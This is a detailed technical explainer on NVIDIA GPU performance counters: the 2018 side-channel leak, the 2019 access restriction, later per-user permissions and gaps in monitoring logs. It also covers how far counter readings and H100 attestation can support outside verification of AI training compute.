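Naghibijouybari and colleagues had tested two defences for the free-memory readings, using 50 websites. The first limits how often a program can query free memory, but even at two queries a second, the classifier kept a precision of about 40%. The second rounds the readings. Rounding to the nearest 8 megabytes or so cut precision to about 7%. Combining 4-megabyte rounding with a query limit brought it down to almost 4%, close to the 2% expected from random guessing.

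The researchers expected similar limits to work for performance counters but did not test them. NVIDIA instead restricted access to permitted users, who still get exact readings. Rounded or less frequent counts would have made the profiler less useful for everyone, including people who don't share their machines. However, the restriction protects nobody once an administrator reopens the counters to all users, which developers often have reason to request.

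NVIDIA also did not remove the interference between programs that causes the leak, so a spy program can still exploit it by timing its own work, for example. The 2019 article mentions a design, which two of its authors helped develop, that detects a suspicious pattern and then separates competing programs inside each multiprocessor. That would address the interference itself but reduce some of the sharing that makes a GPU efficient.

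Nvidia's driver update could not protect other manufacturers' chips, which also have performance counters. The researchers sent a draft of their 2018 paper to AMD and Intel, and in 2019 they reported that similar attacks were possible on graphics processors built into the same chip as the main processor, including Intel's.

A customer may be the administrator of a virtual machine while sharing the physical GPU with strangers. If the restriction depended only on administrator status inside the virtual machine, every such customer would have access to the counters. NVIDIA therefore referred operators of its virtual GPU software to separate instructions for the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines and belongs to the owner of the physical machine.

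Researchers have found more leaks since then. NVBleed (2025) showed that timing and performance counters on NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs, can reveal what other users' programs are doing. PAGE404 (October 2026) continues this line of work.

### What the change cost developers

Many developers discovered the restriction when their profilers stopped working. In the NVIDIA forum thread *The user does not have permission to profile on the target device*, pritam01gharat asked why nvprof, an older NVIDIA profiler, suddenly needed root access. NVIDIA staff explained the security reason and linked to instructions for restoring access to the counters. When another user found that the instructions did not work, staff replied that the page had contained an error and posted a corrected command.

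Some users later found that the old value was still in force after they changed the setting and restarted, including one with a DGX Station, a workstation that NVIDIA itself sells. Another eventually discovered that the change also required rebuilding a file that Linux loads at start-up. A user with a Jetson board, a small computer for robots and other devices, could not profile as root because the Python modules that the program needed were not available to root. NVIDIA replied that its profilers had to run as root on that hardware.

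On Windows, NVIDIA's driver 425.25 for Tesla data-centre cards, which also came with a release of the CUDA toolkit, had a bug that prevented administrators from restoring access to the counters through the control panel. NVIDIA suggested switching the driver to another mode or installing a different version.

Some ways around the restriction created larger risks than the leak. One user in the forum thread decided to downgrade everything, which would also undo the security update. Another ran the profiler with `sudo`, the Linux command that runs a program as root. The profiler then starts the developer's own program as root too, so a bug in unfinished code can damage the whole machine. On a single-user computer, that risk outweighs the protection the restriction offers, because a spy is probably not present.

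The restriction affected people who run clusters as well as those who tune programs. NVIDIA's *Version 418.197.02(Linux)/427.33(Windows)* (2021), the release notes for a data-centre driver, lists as a known issue that tools need administrator privileges to read performance counters, and gives NVLink utilization as the example.

*Bug#1009720* (Kastner, 2022) suggested that Debian, a widely used version of Linux, lift the restriction on any machine where someone installs Nsight Compute, since developers on that machine would want to use it. That would be convenient, but it would also lift the restriction on shared research servers, where people install profilers and one user might spy on another. The restriction has remained the default. In March 2026, *How-To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non-Admin Users*, a guide by Kambli for customers of the cloud company Crusoe, still explained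 how to change it. NVIDIA's newest drivers let an administrator grant access to chosen users instead of to everyone.

### Whom the restriction protects

The restriction protects users of the same machine from one another. It relies on the administrator being trustworthy, which is a reasonable assumption on a university server or a company's cluster. It does not protect a tenant from the owner, who can read the counters whatever the setting. NVIDIA's confidential mode, which disables the counters, is meant for tenants who want that protection.

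Nvidia's 2019 restriction does not help a verifier determine whether a reading has been altered. NVIDIA and NVD scored CVE-2018-6260 differently, but both recorded that it has no effect on integrity, meaning that it does not let an attacker alter anything. The vulnerability concerned who could see the counts, and the fix changed only that. It did not add signatures to the readings or make it harder for an administrator to change them.

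The Riverside experiments show that counters carry information about a computation, since a spy program could estimate the size of a network's layer using only the disturbance to its own work. The spy could rely on the driver to report accurate counts, but an inspector using the same counters to learn about a training run would be relying on a driver that the owner can replace. An inspector with only an ordinary account also could not start the profiler until the owner gave permission.

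## Granting, refusing and checking access to the counters

On a current Linux machine, an administrator can open the counters to other users in two ways. The older is a single setting for the whole machine, which NVIDIA introduced with the 2019 restriction. The newer, added in driver release 610 (R610), lets the administrator choose particular users or groups. UbuntuHandbook's *NVIDIA 610.43.02 Released with HDR Output Support for Linux* (2026) dates the first R610 version to 26 May 2026. Both can be active at once, so an inspector who checks only the older setting may be wrong about who has access.

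### The default

According to NVIDIA's driver manual, only root and users with CAP_SYS_ADMIN can read the counters by default, and an administrator who opens them to other users accepts a security risk. Linux divides root's powers into separate privileges called capabilities, and CAP_SYS_ADMIN is one of the broadest.

The driver's source code confirms this default. In Debian's copy of *nv-reg.h*, a header file from NVIDIA's driver 555.58.02, the line that sets the value turns the restriction on. A comment higher up in the file still lists "do not restrict" as the default, but it is probably left over from early 2019, before NVIDIA changed the default.

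In a 2023 version of NVIDIA's driver, the code that applies the setting also restricts access if it finds no value, except in NVIDIA's debugging and development builds, which leave the counters open. To enforce the restriction, the driver removes the profiling registers from its map of registers that user programs may access. On a machine that uses the GSP, the list of profiling registers apparently comes from the firmware, but the driver on the host controls whether they are removed from the map.

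### The older setting

The older setting is a kernel module parameter, `NVreg_RestrictProfilingToAdminUsers`. A value of 1 limits the counters to administrators, and 0 opens them to everyone. The administrator sets the value in a configuration file that the module reads when it loads, so a change usually requires a reboot. The administrator can also reload the module by hand, but only after stopping every process that uses it. Either method interrupts work on a busy cluster.

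The setting also cannot distinguish between users. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Unable to get GPU profile on Linux with CAP_SYS_ADMIN enabled user*, someone wanted to profile from one account without opening the counters to everyone. The account apparently had CAP_SYS_ADMIN, but profiling still failed, and the user eventually set the value to 0. In *Enable NVIDIA Nsight Compute Profiling for Your Customers*, msaroufim tells GPU cloud providers to set it to 0 on every host, which is reasonable only where customers do not share a host.

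Since release 565 (R565), NVIDIA's driver has also accepted CAP_PERFMON, a narrower Linux privilege for performance monitoring, so a user can profile without the wide powers of CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Outside a container, however, CAP_PERFMON does not work in Linux's "secure execution mode", which applies when a program gains privileges from its own file. Attaching CAP_PERFMON to the profiler's file would therefore probably fail.

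### Permissions for particular users

R610 introduced three permissions. NVIDIA calls them capabilities too, but they are separate from the Linux privileges of that name.

| Permission | What it allows |
|---|---|
| `profiler-context` | Profiling within one program's hardware context |
| `profiler-device` | The same, plus profiling across the whole GPU |
| `trace-device` | Collecting hardware traces, which are records of events over time, across the whole GPU |

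The first two permissions match the scopes of CUPTI metrics, each of which has either context or device scope, according to NVIDIA. The narrower permission, `profiler-context`, may still be risky on a shared GPU. The spy program in the 2018 experiments read only the counts for its own kernels, so such a program might need no other permission.

Each permission has a special file in `/dev/nvidia-caps`, and any user who can read that file has the permission. The administrator can therefore use ordinary file permissions to grant access to one user, a group or everybody. Root and users with CAP_SYS_ADMIN or CAP_PERFMON always have access. A permission covers the whole machine and cannot be limited to one GPU, but it does not let anyone profile a GPU they could not already use.

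Other programs can undo a grant by accident. The driver cannot create the special files itself for licensing reasons, so a helper program called `nvidia-modprobe` creates them. Tools such as nvidia-smi start the helper automatically, and it can reset a file to its default, which lets only root read it. The administrator can prevent this by writing `DeviceFileModify: 0` to the permission's entry under `/proc/driver/nvidia/capabilities`. Linux rebuilds `/dev` and `/proc` at every boot, so the administrator normally has to repeat the grant each time.

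Two examples on NVIDIA's help page need care. One protects the `profiler-context` file from being reset, but the commands after it grant access to `profiler-device`. The other creates a group for people who may profile and gives the file's group read access, but never assigns the file to the new group, so an administrator who copied the commands exactly would give access to the `root` group instead.

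The older setting takes priority when it is 0:

| Older setting | R610 permissions | Who can read the counters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | Everyone |
| 1 | None granted | Administrators and users with CAP_PERFMON |
| 1 | Some granted | The same people, plus the chosen users, within the scope of their permissions |

NVIDIA plans to remove the older setting in a future release. By late November 2026, according to NVIDIA's forum, the current Linux drivers were 620.73.04 and 615.78.08, both newer than R610. But data centres often stay on older drivers, and NVIDIA's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions* lists support for R595 until March 2027 and for R580 until June 2028. Machines with those drivers have only the older setting and the Linux privileges. Administrators who upgrade may not notice the new permissions, because NVIDIA's *610 release feedback & discussion* omits them from its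 list of changes.

### Containers, virtual machines and Windows

A container packages a program with the files it needs but shares the host's kernel, so the host's driver controls whether the program can profile. The administrator can allow profiling on the host or start the container with extra privileges. NVIDIA's example adds CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which weakens the separation between the container and the host. CAP_PERFMON is safer on drivers that accept it. With R610, the administrator can also control which containers can reach the permission files by using cgroups, the Linux feature that limits what a group of processes may use.

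A virtual machine has its own kernel and its own driver. In the 2023 source code, NVIDIA's driver restricts the counters on a host that provides virtual GPUs, whatever the setting. The driver inside the virtual machine reads its own copy of the setting. A tenant with root access there can change that copy, so any real barrier has to be on the host.

On Windows, an administrator can use the NVIDIA control panel to limit access to the counters to administrators (the default) or allow it for all users. NVIDIA has moved this setting to its newer NVIDIA App and plans to remove it from the control panel. NVIDIA warns that the setting may not persist if someone adds or removes a GPU, so an inspector should check it again after any such change.

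### Checking who has access

On a Linux machine, an inspector can check access in four steps:

1. Find the driver version, which nvidia-smi displays.
2. Read `RmProfilingAdminOnly` in `/proc/driver/nvidia/params`. If it is 0, every user has access.
3. If it is 1 and the driver is R610 or later, find each permission's number in `/proc/driver/nvidia-caps/sys-minors`. Then use `ls -al` and `getfacl` to see who can read the file with that number in `/dev/nvidia-caps`.
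4. List the accounts and containers that have root access, CAP_SYS_ADMIN or CAP_PERFMON.

On R610 and later, `RmProfilingAdminOnly` shows only the older setting. It stays at 1 even if the administrator has granted all three permissions to every user, so an inspector who stops after the second step would record the machine as restricted when anyone could profile on it. Kambli's guide for Crusoe customers stops there, which was correct in March 2026, two months before R610.

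In the third step, if the administrator has granted access to one particular user, `ls -al` shows this only as a plus sign after the file's permissions. The inspector has to run `getfacl` to see the user's name.

The inspector can also test whether an account has access to the counters. On a restricted H100, Kambli ran `ncu --query-metrics`, the Nsight Compute command for listing available metrics, and got the permission error ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM. In the 2019 versions of Nsight Compute, according to NVIDIA, the result depends on the privileges of the user running the profiled program. The inspector should therefore start both the profiler and the test program from the account being tested. Recent versions also show profiling permissions in a device information tab, according to NVIDIA's *1. Release Notes*.

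### An auditor's account on a shared server

Suppose a cloud provider wants an auditor to check whether tenants are running the kind of work they declared. The tenants share a server with driver 620.73.04 and have ordinary accounts. The provider leaves the older setting at 1, creates an account called `auditor`, and runs these commands as root:

```
nvidia-modprobe -f /proc/driver/nvidia/capabilities/profiler-device
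echo "DeviceFileModify: 0" > /proc/driver/nvidia/capabilities/profiler-device
setfacl -m u:auditor:r /dev/nvidia-caps/nvidia-cap4324
```

The first command creates the permission's file, the second stops other programs from resetting it, and the third lets the auditor's account read it. The number 4324 comes from NVIDIA's example, so the provider should look up the right number on its own server.

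The auditor needs `profiler-device` because `profiler-context` would not cover the tenants' programs. The auditor's tool may also have to request device-level metrics, since NVIDIA says that CUPTI's record of available counters includes only context-level metrics by default.

The provider can then check that `RmProfilingAdminOnly` is still 1, that `getfacl` lists the auditor, and that a tenant who tries to profile gets the permission error. The provider also has to check whether any tenant's container has CAP_SYS_ADMIN or CAP_PERFMON, because either capability would still let the tenant profile.

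This arrangement has drawbacks. The auditor's permission covers every GPU that the account can use, so the provider can exclude a GPU only by blocking the account's access to it. The auditor may have to take turns with the provider's own monitoring, since NVIDIA's *What's new in Nsight Perf SDK 2025.5* still lists a limit of one profiling session per GPU. Tenants also have to trust the auditor, who may be able to infer something about their work from the counts.

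With R580, the provider could not grant the permission this way. Setting the older parameter to 0 would also give the tenants access to the counters, and root access would give the auditor control of the server. The provider would probably do best to run the auditor's tools in a container with CAP_PERFMON, which R580 accepts.

### When the owner is under inspection

In the example, the settings are useful because the tenants cannot change them. If a regulator sent the auditor to check the provider instead, the provider could run the same three commands and the auditor would see the same output, but it would prove nothing about the provider.

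Every check depends on software that the provider can modify. The kernel driver produces the text in `/proc`, and the operating system reports who can read the files in `/dev/nvidia-caps`. The auditor would have to trust both to believe the results.

Even accurate settings show only who has access to the counters now, not who had it earlier. A user with access may also get inaccurate readings.

An ordinary account gets a permission error on any machine with the default settings, so the error is no sign that the provider is hiding something. But if a regulator used a legal power to demand access to the counters and the provider refused, the regulator could act on that refusal without trusting any of the provider's software.

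## How a counter record becomes incomplete or false

Even someone with full access to the counters can end up with a record that has gaps or wrong numbers. Many of the causes are innocent, such as operators pausing monitoring, restarting machines or updating drivers as part of ordinary work. A verifier needs to know what these events look like in a log before treating a gap as suspicious.

### Gaps from ordinary monitoring

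A performance counter counts only while software has it configured and running. If nobody started monitoring before a job began, no tool can recover the missing counts afterwards. NVIDIA's *Feature Overview*, another chapter of the DCGM manual, likewise warns that DCGM's job statistics are reliable only if the operator turns on recording before the job starts.

GPM, the newer interface on Hopper and later chips, handles gaps in sampling better. Wassermann and colleagues explain that it calculates metrics from counters that add up continuously, so a burst of work between two samples still affects the result. A monitoring program that missed ten minutes of samples could in principle still get an average for that period, if it had kept the sample from before the gap and nobody had reloaded the driver.

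Conflicts between tools are another common cause, because some monitoring hardware serves only one client at a time. NVIDIA advises operators to pause DCGM's collection before a developer runs a profiler such as Nsight Compute, and to resume it afterwards:

```
dcgmi profile --pause
dcgmi profile --resume
```

Between the two commands, DCGM records blank values for its profiling metrics. The pause applies to every GPU that this copy of DCGM monitors, even if the developer profiles only one. On a server with eight GPUs, an hour of profiling therefore leaves an hour blank in the record of all eight. If developers paused DCGM for 72 minutes a day on every server, 5% of the cluster's record would be blank. The gap lasts longer if someone forgets the second command.

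A blank means DCGM took no measurement, while a zero normally means the GPU was idle. DCGM provides a test for blanks, but a reporting program that skipped it and replaced blanks with zeros would make unmeasured time look like idle time. DCGM itself also reports zeros for a busy GPU in some cases. Some older chips cannot collect all the metrics at once, so DCGM switches between groups of metrics, which produces these zeros at high sampling rates.

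If nobody pauses DCGM, the second tool usually gets an error. DCGM's own message is that "the affected resource is in use". In the forum thread *Question about GPU Operator (DCGM) relation ship?*, Nsight Compute failed on a system with NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which manages GPUs in Kubernetes clusters and starts DCGM by default. In another thread, *gpu-metrics-devices fails with "Already under profiling"*, an A100 user got a results file from Nsight Systems that lacked the GPU metrics. Such a gap is easier to miss than an error because the file looks complete.

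Tenants can also cause gaps in the record. Alibaba Cloud's *Disable specific metric collection for GPU pods* (2025) describes how customers can, from inside their own containers, turn off metrics that conflict with a profiler while they use it. The affected GPUs include the T4, A10 and L20. If a provider used those metrics to check its tenants, a tenant could turn them off at any time.

Such conflicts should be rarer on newer chips. Wassermann and colleagues saw no interference between GPM and either DCGM or the Nsight tools. But NVIDIA doesn't limit its advice about pausing to older chips, so a log from H100s may contain pauses just because the operator followed the manual.

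### Restarts and driver updates

According to NVIDIA's *Feature Overview*, some information about a GPU is stored in the InfoROM, a small permanent memory on the board, and the rest lasts only until the kernel driver shuts the GPU down. NVML's energy total belongs to the second group, since *Device Queries*, a chapter of NVIDIA's NVML manual, defines it as the energy used since the driver was last reloaded.

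On Linux, the driver can reload without anyone requesting it. According to NVIDIA's nvidia-smi manual, the driver unloads when no program is using it, unless the administrator has turned on "persistence mode", which is off by default after every reboot. Without persistence mode, NVIDIA's count of recent memory errors may restart each time someone runs a program. Continuous monitoring prevents this by keeping the driver in use.

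An administrator can also reset a GPU to clear a fault. The reset clears hardware and software state, and it cannot start until every program, including the monitoring software, has stopped using the GPU. The log therefore has a gap that begins before the reset. A reboot has the same effects on every GPU in the machine.

The first utilization readings after a restart may overstate customer use. If memory error correction is on, the driver scrubs the GPU's memory as it starts, and nvidia-smi can show high utilization even when no customer is running anything.

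Sometimes a GPU is missing from the record entirely. DCGM's default list shows only active GPUs, with a note if there are others, and an operator has to add the `-a` option to see those that are detached, lost or inaccessible. An inspector who counted GPUs from the default list would miss these and overestimate the record's coverage.

A driver update may leave no lasting gap but change what a number means. NVIDIA's *Change Log* for NVML has several examples:

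- Release 570 reverted a fix for a bug that made traffic on the PCIe connection between GPU and host appear 1,000 times larger than it was.
- Release 575 changed how a memory-error count treats temporary and permanent errors.
- Release 580 renumbered some of the fields through which programs request readings, because two groups of numbers overlapped. A tool built with the old numbers could ask for one quantity and receive another.
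- Release 615 changed a memory query so that it takes account of partitions when a program inside one makes the request.

A 1,000-fold error is easy to spot, but a change in a metric's definition might move a reading by only a few percent. The log needs to include the driver and tool versions, or nobody will be able to tell whether the workload or the metric changed.

The table lists the signs that each cause would normally leave.

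| Cause | What the log would show |
|---|---|
| Nobody started the monitoring | No entries before the start time |
| Someone paused DCGM | Blank profiling metrics on all of the server's GPUs, while power and temperature readings continue |
| Another tool held the counters | A "resource in use" error, or a results file without GPU metrics |
| DCGM was switching between metrics | Scattered zeros while other readings show a busy GPU |
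| Driver reload | A short gap, after which the energy total restarts near zero |
| GPU reset | A gap on the GPUs concerned, after their programs stop |
| Reboot | A gap on all the machine's GPUs at once, and a new start-up time in the operating system's log |
| Driver update | A new version number, possibly with a sudden step in one metric |

These signs help an honest operator explain a gap, but they can't rule out a deliberate one, because an owner could pause DCGM or reboot a machine on purpose and get the same entries.

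### How much computation a gap could hide

A verifier who cannot tell why readings are missing can still work out the most that the GPUs could have done in that time. Suppose a cluster has 1,000 H100s and the verifier wants to account for 30 days:

- 1,000 GPUs × 30 days × 24 hours = 720,000 GPU-hours.
- If 5% of these have no readings, the gap is 36,000 GPU-hours, or about 130 million GPU-seconds.
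- An H100's published peak for ordinary 16-bit matrix arithmetic is 989 trillion operations per second. Multiplying by the gap gives at most about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The cluster could perform only a little over 1% of that during the gap. Even at peak speed, the whole cluster would need about 117 days to reach the threshold. A regulator concerned only with that threshold could therefore tolerate the gap for a cluster of this size, provided the developer had no large amount of computing elsewhere.

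The amount of computation a gap can hide grows with the size of the cluster. With 100,000 GPUs, the same 5% gap could hide up to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for a whole training run above the threshold. To keep the hidden amount under a tenth of the threshold, the owner of that cluster could leave no more than about 0.4% of the month unrecorded. A fixed coverage requirement such as "95% of GPU-hours" would therefore be lenient for the largest clusters, which matter most.

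The bound is deliberately high, because real training jobs run well below peak speed and the GPUs may have been off for part of the gap. It also depends on the number format. An H100's peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic is about twice as high, which would double the bound to 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

The timing of the gaps affects how useful they would be to a developer hiding a training run. The same 36,000 GPU-hours could mean that all 1,000 GPUs went unrecorded for 36 hours, or that 50 GPUs went unrecorded all month. Either would give the developer a block of GPUs that could work together. Thousands of short gaps scattered at random among the machines would be much harder to use, because a large training job needs many GPUs at the same time.

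Other telemetry can sometimes narrow the bound. NVML's energy total keeps rising while DCGM is paused, because pausing DCGM does not reload the driver. The increase over the pause roughly indicates whether the GPU was busy. This comparison is not possible after a driver reload.

The calculation limits only what could be in the gap. It assumes that the readings for the other 95% are true and that the list of GPUs is complete. If the owner falsified those readings or kept another 1,000 GPUs in a different building, the true total could be far higher, and the calculation would not show it.

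### What the owner can change at each layer

The six layers of the read path differ in how well they resist a deliberate change.

| Layer | Can the owner replace it? | Does a signature protect it? | Would a change leave a trace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Performance counter | No, but software can change its settings | No, the count is unsigned | Physical tampering probably would; a change of settings may not |
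| 2. GSP firmware | Only with another release signed by NVIDIA | Yes | A different release has a different version number |
| 3. Kernel driver | Yes | None that the owner cannot get around | Perhaps in the host's logs, which the owner controls |
| 4. User library | Yes | None that the owner cannot get around | The file would differ from NVIDIA's copy |
| 5. Tool | Yes | None that the owner cannot get around | The file would differ from the published copy, if there is one |
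| 6. Report | Yes | No | Only if it disagreed with another record |

NVIDIA's signature in the second row covers the firmware file, not the readings that the firmware sends to the driver.

Linux can refuse to load drivers that lack an approved signature, but the machine's owner decides which signatures to approve and whether to use the feature at all. The feature protects an honest owner from intruders but gives an outside verifier very little assurance that the driver is unmodified.

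For the cases in the third, fourth and fifth rows, an inspector could look for traces by comparing the installed files with published ones. If the owner's operating system does the comparison, the inspector has to trust that system. Reading the disk on the inspector's own computer avoids this problem but shows only what was on the disk that day.

The report is the easiest layer to falsify, since anyone who can edit the file can change it. A verifier can limit changes made in hindsight by requiring the owner to send readings every hour instead of once a year, so that the owner can't alter March's figures in December to match a declaration. The owner could still falsify readings before sending them, but would have to do so continuously and keep them consistent with anything else the verifier might later learn.

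### Can a privileged host reset, forge or suppress a counter?

The claim that it can is an untested remark in the introduction to Monfared and colleagues' paper. The three verbs need separate answers.

The driver's design lets the owner suppress counter readings without modifying anything. The standard software allows an administrator to pause monitoring, leave it off or refuse other users access.

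Resetting performance counters is also a normal function of the driver. But on NVIDIA's Ampere and later chips, even an administrator cannot use nvidia-smi to clear the lifetime totals of memory errors. Monfared and colleagues' phrase "on-device counters" is too broad if it includes these totals.

The owner could forge a record by giving the verifier a false number or by attaching a false label to a true count, which would mislead the verifier just as much. Giving a false number requires no control over the firmware, because the owner can modify the open driver and everything after it in the read path.

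The other meaning is making the chip hold or return a false count, so that even a driver that doesn't alter readings would report it. With the GSP firmware off, there is no firmware to compromise. With it on, NVIDIA's published headers do not show whether the firmware would let a host write a chosen value into the count. If the firmware would not allow this, the owner would need to defeat NVIDIA's signature or find a flaw in the signed firmware.

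Monfared and colleagues are therefore right about the readings that reach a verifier, but they have not shown the same for the counts inside the chip. The difference hardly matters to a verifier today, because readings leave the chip unsigned. It would matter a great deal if NVIDIA added signatures, because falsifying a reading would then require an attack on the firmware or the chip, which is much harder than editing software the owner already controls.

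### What a tamper-evident counter would need

A counter is tamper-evident if an owner cannot falsify it without leaving a sign that an inspector would find. For a verifier who wanted to measure computation, it would need these properties:

- It always runs, and software cannot change what it counts.
- Its total only rises, so a lower reading than last month's is proof that something is wrong.
- The total survives driver reloads, GPU resets and power cuts.
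- The chip signs each reading together with its own identity, using a key that the owner cannot extract.
- Each signed reading includes a fresh random number from the verifier, so the owner cannot present an old one again.
- Opening the chip or its enclosure to alter the counter leaves visible damage or disables it.

Such a counter would make gaps in the log matter much less. The verifier could take one signed reading from each chip at the start of the month and another at the end, and subtract the first from the second. For 1,000 GPUs, that is 2,000 readings. A log that recorded a single metric every second would have about 2.6 billion readings for the same GPUs over the month, and any of them could be missing.

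A 64-bit register that counted single operations would overflow and return to zero after about five hours at an H100's 16-bit peak, which would make it useless for a monthly check. Counting in units of a trillion operations would solve this. The counter's designers would also have to decide how to treat different number formats, since an 8-bit operation uses fewer resources than a 16-bit one but may count the same under a rule expressed in FLOP.

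Even a perfect counter would not reveal what the computation was for. It also couldn't help with a GPU that the owner never declared.

No current NVIDIA counter is documented as having all these properties, but a few have some of them:

| Reading | Only rises? | Survives a driver reload? | Signed by the chip? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profiling counters | Only during a measurement | No | No | Work done |
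| Energy total | Until the driver reloads | No | No | Energy used |
| Lifetime memory errors, Ampere and later | Yes | Yes | No | Faults |
| Driver-loaded time | Yes | Yes | No | Time |

The last row is closest to what a verifier would want. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2026) defines this figure as the cumulative number of seconds the driver has been loaded on the GPU. It belongs to the InfoROM's "black box" data, and programs have been able to read it through NVML since release 595.

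The driver-loaded time could help explain a gap in the log. Suppose a GPU's log covers 684 of the month's 720 hours. If the driver-loaded time rose by 684 hours, the driver was probably not loaded during the gap, which would be consistent with the machine being off for repairs. If it rose by 720 hours, the GPU was available throughout and only the monitoring stopped. Neither figure shows how much work the GPU did, because the driver-loaded time rises at the same rate whether the GPU is idle or busy.

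The figure could also be lost or altered, even though it is stored in permanent memory. The driver writes black-box data to the InfoROM at intervals (NVIDIA's driver source includes a command that returns the time of the last write), so a sudden power cut might lose the most recent part. NVIDIA documents a checksum for the InfoROM, which catches accidental damage. But a checksum is weaker protection than a signature, because anyone able to rewrite the data could generally calculate a new checksum to match. The verifier also still receives the figure through NVML and the owner's driver.

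Release 595 also added what NVIDIA calls "raw" GPM metrics. The change log has no further description of them and no mention of a signature or permanent storage.

Some parts for a better counter already exist. Ansari, citing RAND, notes that NVIDIA builds secret keys into each H100 during manufacture and that the chip checks its firmware's signature at start-up. The chip still lacks a permanent total of the work done and a way to include it in a signed report. NVIDIA could perhaps add the signed report through a firmware update, since the GSP firmware already manages the monitoring hardware. The total would also need storage that the owner cannot rewrite, which may require a new chip or board.

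The separate guarantee processor that Ansari describes would go further, because it could also stop an owner from counting the same operations twice and destroy its keys if someone opened the enclosure. Ansari argues that such hardware should be held to a standard of tamper evidence, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections, because no chip can resist a determined government. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's AI chips to have it.

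## Attested firmware and the mode that switches the counters off

NVIDIA's newer data-centre GPUs can sign a description of their own firmware and settings, but no NVIDIA GPU is documented as signing its counter readings. NVIDIA developed this form of attestation for tenants who want proof that a rented GPU is genuine and properly protected before they send it their data. A verifier could use the same proof to check that the GSP firmware, the second layer of the read path, is really NVIDIA's. But on the H100, the mode that passes attestation also turns off the performance counters.

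### How a GPU attests

NVIDIA keeps most of the firmware involved closed. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) worked out much of the process by intercepting the messages between NVIDIA's software and an H100, then comparing them with NVIDIA's patents.

The process begins in the factory, where NVIDIA burns a unique, permanent private key into fuses on each chip. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, software, firmware and the host never have access to this key. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for the chip, a signed document that identifies the chip's public key as belonging to a genuine NVIDIA GPU.

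When the GPU starts, a small security processor checks NVIDIA's signature on the first piece of GSP firmware, which then checks the rest. The kernel driver supplies the firmware files from the host's memory. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) adds that the hardware prevents any change to the loaded firmware until the next reset.

These signature checks, known as secure boot, are not enough for a tenant. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) point out in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* that signed firmware may still have flaws, or NVIDIA may have revoked it. Anyone who controls the host can also change the GPU's confidential-computing settings.

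The GPU therefore also measures its own state. Each measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the data changes. The GPU combines some of these measurements with the fused secret to create a second key, the attestation key, and signs a certificate for that key with the fused key.

A checking program can then test the GPU in five steps:

1. It collects five certificates, which link the attestation key to the chip's fused key and the fused key to NVIDIA. Two come from the GPU and three from the kernel driver.
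2. It replaces the last certificate, NVIDIA's root certificate, with its own copy, in case someone has modified the driver to supply a false one.
3. It asks an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
4. It requests the attestation report and checks the signature. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration, and a block that identifies the driver and the VBIOS (the start-up firmware stored on the board).
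5. It downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions and compares them with the hashes. If any hash differs from the permitted values, the GPU fails.

A tenant can run the checking program in its own virtual machine or use NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service. NVIDIA also allows local checks at sites with no outside connection, but warns that these checks may use outdated information about revoked certificates. In each case, the root certificate, the revocation list and the reference values all come from NVIDIA, so relying on a pass means trusting NVIDIA.

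### What the report covers and leaves out

The attestation report covers the chip's identity, firmware and current security settings, including the confidential mode, but not how much work the chip has done. A GPU that trained a model at full speed for a month could produce the same measurements as one that sat idle.

Part of the reason is that measurements are compared with reference values, which NVIDIA can publish in advance only for things that should be the same on every correctly configured chip. A total of operations would differ from chip to chip. But the GPU also measures a few things that have no reference value, such as security events, so the report could probably include a total of operations if the chip kept one.

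The GPU's report also cannot show that the kernel driver is unmodified, because the GPU measures only its own state. The report does identify the driver's version. In confidential mode, the driver runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host's processor encrypts and isolates from the owner. The processor makes its own signed measurements of that virtual machine, and NVIDIA's service checks them together with the GPU's report. If those measurements include the driver and the user libraries, attestation can cover the third and fourth layers of the read path, which the owner otherwise controls.

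An attestation report describes the GPU at one moment, and NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up. That is enough for a tenant about to send its data, and the result should hold until the next reset because the loaded firmware cannot change before then. To cover a whole month, a verifier would need a new report after every reset and some way of knowing when the resets happened.

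### The three modes of the H100

The H100 has three modes, CC-Off, CC-On and CC-DevTools. The host selects the mode, which the GPU stores and applies at the next reset. The owner therefore chooses the mode, but the tenant can check it in the attestation report.

CC-Off is ordinary operation, with the counters available.

CC-On is the full confidential mode and requires a host processor with AMD's or Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines. The GPU and the virtual machine agree on encryption keys, and a firewall on the GPU blocks the host from the protected part of the GPU's memory and from most of its registers. Gu, Valdez and colleagues tested the firewall with a program that read every address in the H100's 16-megabyte register window, about 4.2 million reads. The share of reads that returned a value that was neither zero nor an error fell from 7.94% with CC-Off to 0.02%, or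 1,042 addresses, with CC-On. NVIDIA does not document what all of these addresses contain, and Gu and colleagues asked the company to explain why they need to stay visible.

In CC-On, the hardware also disables every performance counter, because someone could use the counts to infer what the GPU is doing, as the 2018 attack did. This is a much stronger barrier than the 2019 restriction, which an administrator can lift by changing a setting. Even a tenant with root access in the confidential virtual machine cannot turn the counters back on. To re-enable them, the owner would have to change the mode and reset the GPU, which would end the tenant's session.

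NVIDIA provides CC-DevTools mode so that developers can still tune programs that will run in confidential mode. It keeps the encrypted transfers of CC-On but switches off security protections and makes the counters available. An owner cannot pass it off as CC-On to a tenant who checks. NVIDIA (2025) states in its release notes that a GPU started in DevTools mode is clearly identified and fails attestation.

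| | CC-Off | CC-DevTools | CC-On |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance counters | Available | Available | Disabled by the hardware |
| Transfers between host and GPU | Not encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Full protection from the host | No | No | Yes |
| Attestation for confidential use | Not active | Fails | Passes if everything matches |

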